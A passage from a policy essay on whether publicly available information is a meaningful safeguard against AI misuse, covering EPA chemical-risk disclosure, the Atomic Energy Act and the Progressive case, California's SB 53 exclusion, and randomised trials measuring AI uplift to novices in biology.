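The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably reduce accidents significantly. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the rule it then proposed with the Department of Justice, set out the evidence. Plants covered by the programme had reported about 1,900 serious accidents in the five years to mid-1999, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. An older public register of toxic emissions suggested that publicity could change what companies did, because reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production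 rose by 28%. The EPA acknowledged that other factors had contributed to the fall.

#### The argument over what was already available

Critics of the proposal said the government had exaggerated the danger, since people could already find similar information or calculate it from public sources. In the final rule, the Department of Justice and EPA (2000) accepted that some of it was public, but replied that nobody had yet assembled the most sensitive parts into a resource as comprehensive and easy to search as the proposed database. Working out the equivalent from public sources was possible, but would take "significant effort and know-how".

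The EPA had good evidence that people look up public information less often when getting it takes effort. Local committees held records on hazardous chemicals at about 560,000 sites, and anyone could ask to see them. The roughly 3,200 committees received about 3,500 requests a year, or about one each. The EPA estimated that the public was at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on a popular website that ranked sites and explained the health effects. Presentation also mattered. A plain online database of toxic emissions drew 240,000 searches a year, while the website that interpreted the same kind of data drew more than half a million page views a month. Searches and page views aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

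These figures describe ordinary residents, who are curious but will not go to much trouble. Someone planning a serious crime may be willing to do much more work. The EPA thought that motivated and skilled people could produce comparable estimates "with relative ease", which is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's emphasis on effort. Both could be right if they had different people in mind, since obscurity hinders someone with little skill or patience much more than it hinders an expert.

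Critics also complained that neither agency had quantified its findings. The agencies answered that they lacked the data, since the estimates were not yet public and no attacker had caused a chemical release at a US plant. They were therefore weighing actual accidents against a possible attack that might be much worse. They gave weight to two plots that the police had stopped, and to the fact that the added risk would begin as soon as the data went online, while companies would take time to make their plants safer.

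The rule they issued in August 2000 was a compromise. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a guide for the public, describes how it works. Anyone who shows photo identification can read the full estimates on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors can see estimates for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, and may take notes but not copies. Less sensitive parts of the plans went online, along with a service that tells people whether an accident might affect their address. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

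Under a strict uniqueness filter, the whole database might have gone online, because much of its substance was available elsewhere. The Justice Department instead treated the assembled, searchable collection as a separate risk. That is closer to the problem with AI, because a language model also assembles and explains what other people have published.

### Testing the procedure against AI

RAND designed its filters for officials deciding whether to publish a dataset they hold. Someone judging an AI system faces a different decision, so the procedure needs two changes.

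Reviewing one item at a time can miss compilation, the combining of separately public facts into something more revealing than any one of them. RAND warned that attackers might gain more from pieces of information together than from each piece separately, but it excluded new information that people might create by combining datasets, citing limits of time and remit. There is some sign of this risk in its results, where 13 of the 36 useful datasets (about 36%) were analytic tools, many of which combined different data so that users could compare places. RAND added that people could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis of other sources.

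Reviewers cannot solve the problem by checking combinations instead. RAND's 629 datasets form 197,506 possible pairs. At one minute per pair, a reviewer would need more than 400 eight-hour days, and there are over 41 million possible groups of three. With an AI system it makes more sense to start at the other end: give people a task, let them use the system, and have specialists judge the assembled result. (Whether a compilation of public facts can be legally secret is a separate dispute, which belongs to the next step.)

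The other change concerns the effort needed to find or recreate the information. RAND's researchers gave the highest rating for alternatives only when many sources existed and the information was easy to recreate, and a middle rating when finding or deriving it took more analysis. But one rating for each dataset cannot show that a novice may be unable to do a search that takes a specialist ten minutes. The rating can also go out of date, because search engines and AI systems keep making obscure information easier to use.

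For an AI system, then, an assessor should ask whether a person could get the same help elsewhere with the same time and skill, instead of asking whether the information is available elsewhere. This comparison with a baseline defines uplift, and an assessor can make it only by testing people, not by searching the web for the same facts.

#### Does withholding one copy achieve anything?

RAND's strongest argument survives these changes. If other copies remain, withholding one achieves little, and RAND warned that it can create a false sense of security and draw attention away from measures that would work better. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose that a person has a chance *p*₁ of finding and understanding the first source, *p*₂ for the second, and so on, and that each attempt is independent. Then:

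**chance of succeeding with at least one source = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

The table uses invented chances to show the effect of withdrawing one source, which in the last two rows is the good one.

| Sources available | Chance before withdrawal | Chance after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, 30% | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Ten equal sources, 30% each | 97% | 96% | 1 |
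| One good source, 60%, and nine poor ones, 5% each | 75% | 37% | 38 |
| The same good source, and nine poor ones that AI has raised to 20% each | 95% | 87% | 8 |

When the sources are about equally good, as in the second row, RAND is right and withdrawing one hardly matters. In the third row, withdrawing the one good source halves the chance of success, even though nine others remain. The Justice Department believed it faced this situation in 2000. RAND and the department can both be right, because the information is "available elsewhere" in both cases.

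The fourth row shows how AI could weaken an information control that used to work. The scattered sources have become easier to use, so withholding the well-organised one now achieves much less, even though nobody has published anything new. The real effect could be smaller, because the model assumes that attempts are independent, whereas a person who cannot understand one source will often fail with the others for the same reason.

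An AI system can also be one of the sources. If only one developer has a model that gives reliable help in a hazard domain, withholding that help could make a large difference. If several comparable models are available and one begins to refuse, users can switch to another, so the case is close to the second row. Each developer could then correctly say that its own refusal would change very little.

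That reasoning fails when every developer follows it. In the second row, withdrawing any one of the ten sources lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point, but withdrawing nine lowers it from 97% to 30%. RAND saw a similar problem among state and local governments. Some restricted their data after 2001 and others did not, with no consistent pattern, and RAND recommended that the federal government give them all common guidance. An assessor who finds that a single refusal would achieve little should also estimate what would happen if the other holders of the information refused, and how likely they are to do so.

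## Third step: decide whether information counts as already public

People can agree that information is on the internet and still disagree about whether it is legally public. Two American laws give nearly opposite answers. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who worked it out from library books, and it can remain secret after it appears on an open website. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, developers can leave a risk out of their assessments if it comes from information that people could already get in much the same form without AI. A dangerous answer may therefore be left out because the same information is on an open website.

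### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act calls its secret category Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies or removes it.

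Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Executive Order 13526*, this ordinary system covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, so a chemist's private work at home falls outside it. A physicist working at home can still create Restricted Data, at least on a literal reading of the Act, and lawyers call such information "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who wrote a paper on nuclear weapons in 1976 using only public sources. By their account, the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute.

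Read literally, the definition would classify much ordinary science and engineering, so the Department of Energy narrows it by regulation. The rules in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, presume that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. Before classifying anything new, an official must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national defence and security. The official then weighs seven criteria, beginning with whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. Other criteria include whether release would help foreign weapons programmes or terrorists, and how much publication would benefit public debate. An official with significant doubt cannot classify the information.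 The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, also makes it federal policy to encourage the exchange of scientific and technical information about atomic energy.

As an extra safeguard for private work, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and announce the decision without revealing the information. This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea of "born secret", because nobody should need to decide that information is secret if it has been secret since its creation. A publisher could argue that the information isn't secret until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs, and a prosecutor could reply that the statute contains no such condition.

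Under the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information either, although the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or correct what they read in public sources, because their comments could do more damage than the original publication. The rule used to describe such material as being in the "public domain", but the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) replaced that phrase with "open literature", partly for accuracy. However, if the department has already declassified a subject, it will not classify new information in that subject that has spread widely in the open literature.

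The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets out two offences for passing on Restricted Data. A person who does so intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for life, while one who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way faces up to ten years. Acquiring Restricted Data is a separate offence, but only if done with the same intent, so a curious person who comes across some on a website has not committed it.

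### The Progressive case

The best-known test of these rules began in February 1979. The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

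*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in 1979, sets out both sides' arguments. The magazine said that its article contained only what any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. The government replied that some of the article had never been published anywhere. It also argued that even information from public sources could become secret when it was "drawn together, synthesized and collated" in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. In the government's view, the article was dangerous because it explained together several concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

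This was an argument from compilation, an idea already familiar from ordinary classification. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an executive order that let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed an additional connection that needed protection and was not revealed by the items separately. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter in a treatise on government secrecy, cautions that officials should classify only what they can actually keep from an adversary. That is difficult when every item is in a library. In the Progressive case, the government applied the idea to a journalist's work rather than to its own files.

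#### Why the judge stopped publication

Judge Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against publication, on 26 March. He relied partly on compilation, but he also found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything in print. Where the information was public, he gave weight to the skill needed to use it, because the author had to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses.

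The court found that the article contained unpublished concepts, so it never had to decide whether an article made entirely of public facts could be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson describe Morland's information as publicly available, but that was the magazine's position and the judge rejected it. The case therefore gives less support than their account suggests for restricting an AI model's summary of public web pages.

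The judge thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

Warren also had to overcome the First Amendment's strong presumption against prior restraint, meaning an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. He considered that case different because the Papers were historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute applied. He compared Morland's technical details to wartime troop movements, which the Court had said in 1931 that a government could keep out of print.

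The judge's deciding reason was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would take important rights from the magazine, though a later court could restore them, while wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. This reasoning is attractive but hard to limit, because a judge who compares only the worst outcomes, and not how likely each one is, could justify stopping almost any publication about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

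#### How the case ended

The magazine soon asked the judge to lift the order, arguing that the information was already public. The government had declassified two relevant reports by mistake and left them on open library shelves for several years, and newspapers and magazines had printed articles on the subject. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused in June 1979, in a second ruling with the same title. The judge could not tell whether any foreign government had read the reports, but held that, as a matter of law, declassifying them by mistake had not put them in the public domain. He found the articles speculative and too general to compare with Morland's.

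A newspaper then published similar information in September, and the government gave up the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on the law (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, calls the Act's secrecy provision "astonishingly broad and vague and sweeping" and describes resisting the government's attempt to avoid a ruling.

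Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, reports that The Progressive ran the article in November and thinks that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent. The precedent is limited, because a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts and this one concerned a temporary order that the government stopped defending. The order had also failed in practice because other people could supply the same information, which is consistent with RAND's uniqueness filter.

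### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could cover information that a model arrives at. The Act covers information however a person arrives at it, and they see no reason to treat a model differently. If a model gave instructions for a nuclear weapon, it might well be communicating Restricted Data, and they think there is a high chance of liability even if the model had assembled the answer from public sources. The government could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs before any harm occurred, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the law.

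They then ask whether the model itself could be a secret. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. Filtering is extremely difficult with an open-weight model. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, its weights, or the part of them that holds the information, might have been secret from the moment of training, in which case publishing them would be the offence.

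This goes well beyond anything a court decided in 1979. Officials could mark the passages they objected to in Morland's article, but nobody can reliably identify which of the billions of numbers in a model's weights hold a particular fact. Whether a set of weights "incorporates" information would probably depend on how easily people could get it out. That would have to be tested, and the answer could change if someone found a better way to question the model.

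#### Knowledge and intent

Someone who publishes an article has usually read it, but an AI developer has not read most of what its model will write and may not know that a particular answer exists. The main offence requires at least reason to believe that the information will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It seems hard to argue that a company had reason to believe this about an answer it never saw.

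Zhang and Henderson think a court might bridge this gap easily. In their reading, Judge Warren largely assumed that the magazine had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article was harmful. They add that AI companies have supplied evidence against themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than a year earlier.

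A general warning about future models is weak evidence of what a company knew about one answer. But if courts accepted it, a developer that tested its models and published the results would face more legal risk than one that never tested them. A developer also cannot easily find out whether an answer is Restricted Data, because officials with access may not comment on public material. When The Progressive asked the department to check its article, the request led to the lawsuit.

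Some developers may also face a different offence. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* applies to current and former federal employees, contractors and licensees, among others. The government must show that they knowingly communicated the data to an unauthorised person and had reason to believe it was Restricted Data, but not that they expected it to cause harm. AI companies that sell services to federal agencies might count as contractors, but it would be hard to prove that they knowingly communicated an answer that no employee had seen.

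#### Free speech and state law

An order against releasing a model would raise the same constitutional problem as the order against The Progressive. A court would also have to decide whether a model's answers are anyone's speech, and whether publishing weights is more like publishing a book or distributing a machine. The 1979 opinion offers no guidance on either question, but it suggests that a judge who believes the worst case is a nuclear war may be willing to issue an order before resolving the constitutional principle.

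The Act could also displace state laws. Zhang and Henderson note that it has no clause preserving the states' powers, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information. A state law that penalised developers for their models' answers on nuclear topics would be vulnerable. A law that only required developers to describe how they assess such risks would probably be safer, because it would not regulate the information itself.

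Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for nuclear secrets. Private conversations may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller ones will need a known procedure. They also doubt whether limits on information are the right tool. Phillips and Morland came into conflict with the Act by assembling information they could find, decades before language models. If an ordinary person's AI system can do the same, Zhang and Henderson suggest, governance should perhaps concentrate on later steps. This argument is strong for small groups seeking nuclear weapons, because fissile material is hard to get, but weaker for states, which were Judge Warren's concern.

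### California's exclusion for public information

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training, to publish certain information about those models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law does not make any information secret or stop anyone from publishing it.

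AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The definition leaves out a risk if it comes from information in a model's output that is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, but foundation models do not count as sources for this purpose. Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots.

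The law excludes foundation models as sources, so an answer does not count as public if the only other place to get it is an existing chatbot or an open-weight model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a new model by showing that last year's model gave the same answer. In this respect the law is closer to OpenAI's 2021 baseline than to a comparison with today's tools.

The exclusion also covers only information. A model that carries out a cyberattack by itself is not exempt, even if many public manuals describe the technique, because the harm would come from the model's actions.

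#### Where the exclusion came from

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Zhang and Henderson, it would have made developers liable if a model produced "novel or non-public" information about these weapons that led directly to mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. He thought it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it lacked a basis in evidence.

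Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk, meaning any risk AI models create beyond those society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains how the new bill took up that advice. It also lists the public-information exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

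The committee's analysis may help explain what the exclusion means. It contrasts a search engine, which can direct people to information, with a frontier model, which can synthesise the information and guide the user. If synthesis is part of the danger the law addresses, the exclusion should not cover a model's explanation merely because the information it draws on is online. But the analysis is not law, and a developer could point out that the legislature added the exclusion to narrow the bill.

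New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as that law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions of models and developers, while New York lets regulators make rules. New York may therefore be the first state to say officially what "substantially similar" means.

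The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk from these weapons as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the harm they could do. Under that wording, what is already public helps show how high the barriers were, and a model could lower them by making public information much easier to use.

### Ten facts from ten pages

Suppose ten facts each appear on a separate public web page, and no page explains how they fit together. A user asks a model a question, and the model combines the ten facts into one explanation suited to the user's level of knowledge. Is that explanation already public?

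The Atomic Energy Act does not apply if the facts concern biology, explosives or software. If they concern nuclear weapons, the explanation could be Restricted Data even if all ten facts are unclassified, but only if a court accepts the compilation argument the government made in 1979. The Secretary might have to declare the explanation secret in writing before anyone could enforce the restriction. To convict the developer, a prosecutor would also have to show that the company, and not just the model, communicated the explanation with the necessary knowledge.

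Under SB 53, the exclusion applies if only the individual facts must be available in "substantially similar" form, since all ten are online, but not if the explanation itself must be, since no page resembles it. The second reading is better because the text refers to the "form" of the information and to "a source" in the singular, and because the committee treated synthesis as something that sets models apart. Even on that reading, the explanation would count towards a catastrophic risk only if it amounted to expert-level help with one of the listed weapons and could materially contribute to harm on the required scale.

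Small changes to the example produce different results. The nuclear column of the table assumes that the explanation falls within the Act's definition.

| Where else the full explanation exists | Atomic Energy Act, if the subject is nuclear weapons | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere; only the ten separate facts are online | Possibly Restricted Data; no appeal court settled the point in 1979 | Probably counts towards the risk |
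| On a government page, after formal declassification | Not Restricted Data | Excluded |
| On a website that published a leak | Still Restricted Data unless the government declassifies it | Probably excluded |
| Only in the answers of other AI models | Possibly Restricted Data | Counts towards the risk |
| On a web page that someone copied from an AI model | Possibly Restricted Data | Unclear |

The leak shows the conflict most clearly. A developer could leave the explanation out of its assessment in California and still commit a federal crime by communicating it, if it had the necessary knowledge. The case in the last row may become common as people post more AI-written text online. The web page is arguably a source other than a foundation model, but if it counts, a developer could leave a dangerous answer out of its assessment because somebody had posted another model's version of it on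 a blog.

SB 53 also does not define "publicly accessible", so it leaves open how hard the other source may be to find. An obscure thesis that contains the whole explanation might satisfy the exclusion even if only a specialist would think to look for it and the model also answered the user's follow-up questions. The model could therefore give a novice a large uplift without any legal risk.

An assessor should therefore look for the closest non-AI source for the explanation as a whole, and record how long a person with the intended user's skills takes to find and understand it. The developer's lawyers need the source to apply the exclusion. Whatever they decide, the assessor should include the recorded time in the estimate of uplift. If the subject is nuclear weapons, the assessor should take legal advice before writing the explanation down.

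## Measuring what AI adds to public sources in biology

Researchers can measure what an AI system adds to public information by giving some people access to it and comparing their results with those of people without access. The best-known experiments of this kind are in biology. Most are randomised controlled trials, the method doctors use to test new medicines. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and set everyone the same task. The control group can use only the public internet, while the other group can also use AI.

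If participants chose whether to use AI, the two groups might also differ in other ways. For example, people who like new technology might pick AI, and they might also be better at the task without it. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in ability, motivation and prior knowledge, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the AI.

### Choices in the design

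Anthropic gives its control groups internet access because it considers the internet "the most easily accessible alternative" to AI. Keeping AI away from a control group has become harder because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) told their control group to use a search tab without these summaries. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network.

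Comparing AI users with a control group that has only the internet shows how much AI as a whole adds, but not how much one new model adds to existing ones.

Hong and colleagues also stopped both groups from asking other people for help. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. This made the groups easier to compare, because no helpful stranger could give one person an advantage. But people without AI might otherwise rely on such help, so the rule may have made AI look more useful than it would be in ordinary life.

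Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and nobody has found a convincing placebo for one. People without AI might get discouraged and try less hard. Researchers can still hide each person's group from whoever judges the results, which is called blinding. Blinding matters most when judges must use discretion, as when they rate a written plan.

Researchers also need enough participants to give a study adequate statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. When a task is so hard that hardly anyone completes it, even a large study can have low power because there are too few successes to compare.

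The task can be a written plan, a set of problems to solve on a computer, or laboratory work. Plans are cheap and safe to test, but experts have to guess whether they would work. Computer problems have right answers and are quick to mark, but they don't test manual skill. Laboratory work is the closest to what worries governments, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers have to use harmless substitutes for anything dangerous.

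### The first trials used written plans

RAND and OpenAI published early studies in 2024. RAND asked people to plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference in quality between plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

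By 2025 the results of planning trials had changed. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan, and biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. Participants with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

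Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot could not show whether the advantage would hold in a laboratory, because it was too small and too easy. Anthropic therefore helped sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject.

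Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (156 hours in all). They attempted five tasks: a warm-up in handling liquids, three core tasks and a measurement task. The core tasks used low-risk materials and represented the main stages of a virology workflow. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, so participants had to work out which method and supplies to use. They could try as often as they liked.

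Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, so that the groups would differ only in access to AI. The 77 people in the AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

Before participants began, the researchers registered the main outcome as the number of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. Two coordinators collected the two groups' samples and mixed them together, and the staff who assessed them did not know which group each sample came from. The team lowered the pass mark for one core task after the laboratory work had ended. Because of the blinding, the people who made this change did not yet know which group it would help, which reduces the suspicion that such a late change would normally raise.

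Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

| Outcome | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Warm-up: handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
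| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: design and assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: production | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The cell-growing task came closest, with a gain of about 14 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour 5.9% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was larger and statistically significant (80% against 63%). This is weaker evidence, because the people who kept attending may have differed between the two groups despite the random assignment.

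In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or good technique look like.

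### Why the result leaves room for a sizeable effect

Active Site notes that with so few completions, one or two people succeeding by luck could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help.

Hong and colleagues estimated that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's results are therefore compatible with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

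In percentage points, a standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. Gupta and colleagues would call uplift material only if the gain were at least 10 points, and by that rule the trial is fairly good evidence against material uplift on the full workflow. An assessor who required the success rate to double could not draw a conclusion either way.

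The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial with about 75 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size would have a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. By a rough calculation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

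#### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated an increase by a factor of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

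The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. They concluded that the average benefit was probably modest, because the interval excludes gains above about 2.6-fold. A doubling may be modest for a student learning laboratory skills, but a developer worried about catastrophic misuse might well consider it important.

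There were also signs that AI helped people who did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage can show up many times. A separate model that accounted for the sequence estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

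None of these figures measures the uplift a real attacker would get. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and let people attempt the tasks separately. An attacker would have to overcome the other barriers as well. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, and the AI group used models that are now more than a year old.

### Much larger gains on a computer

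Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested the same generation of models and found a large effect. Their participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, and nobody went into a laboratory.

The study had two parts. In the first, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered short questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. This compared each person with themselves, so differences in ability mattered less. The other 47 participants, in the second part, had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most completed one long task, either with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

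People with AI answered correctly a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The success rate with AI was about 3.5 times as high, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

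On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices' average score rose from 5% to 28% with AI, while specialists in the field scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the specialists on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and many of the novices had longer.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this set, and they think participants therefore had to read for the answers rather than search for them. The result fits the hypothesis that AI helps most when public knowledge is scattered, but it is weak evidence because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to answer.

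The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. On one test, the best model scored 60% alone, while people with AI averaged 42%. Some users presumably asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Testing only the model would have overestimated what these novices could do with it, though people may get better at using AI with practice.

The study has several weaknesses. Ten people supplied all the answers to the short questions, so the results depend heavily on those individuals. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. A few also found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early.

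The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could get the right answer, which is what language models are best at providing, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could then act on it. It is still unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from a lack of manual skill.

### Bad advice or lack of skill?

One core task in the Active Site trial provides some evidence on this. It was the only task on which the AI group did worse, even though it began with decisions that participants could make entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most likely to help.

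Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request supplies. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. It looked as though AI had told nearly everyone what to do and most of them had lacked the skill to do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, gives a different account, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several options, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore counted what each person used in their final attempt. By this measure, 27 people had made a wrong selection, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Four of those 29 then took the wrong approach. The same 12 successes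 give a rate of 41% among the 29.

| Of the 60 people who requested supplies | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 21% | 41% |
| Failed after a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |
| Failed despite choosing correctly | 44 | 17 |

In the original count, 44 of the 48 failures (92%) seemed to come from the hands-on stage. In the recount, 31 of the 48 (65%) followed a mistake the person had made before that stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the AI was at least part of the problem.

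A better model might therefore have made a considerable difference. If the 31 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, giving 25 out of 77, or 32%. The internet group's rate on this task was 18%, so the AI group would have gone from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 14 percentage points. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who accepted bad advice may also have been less able in the laboratory.

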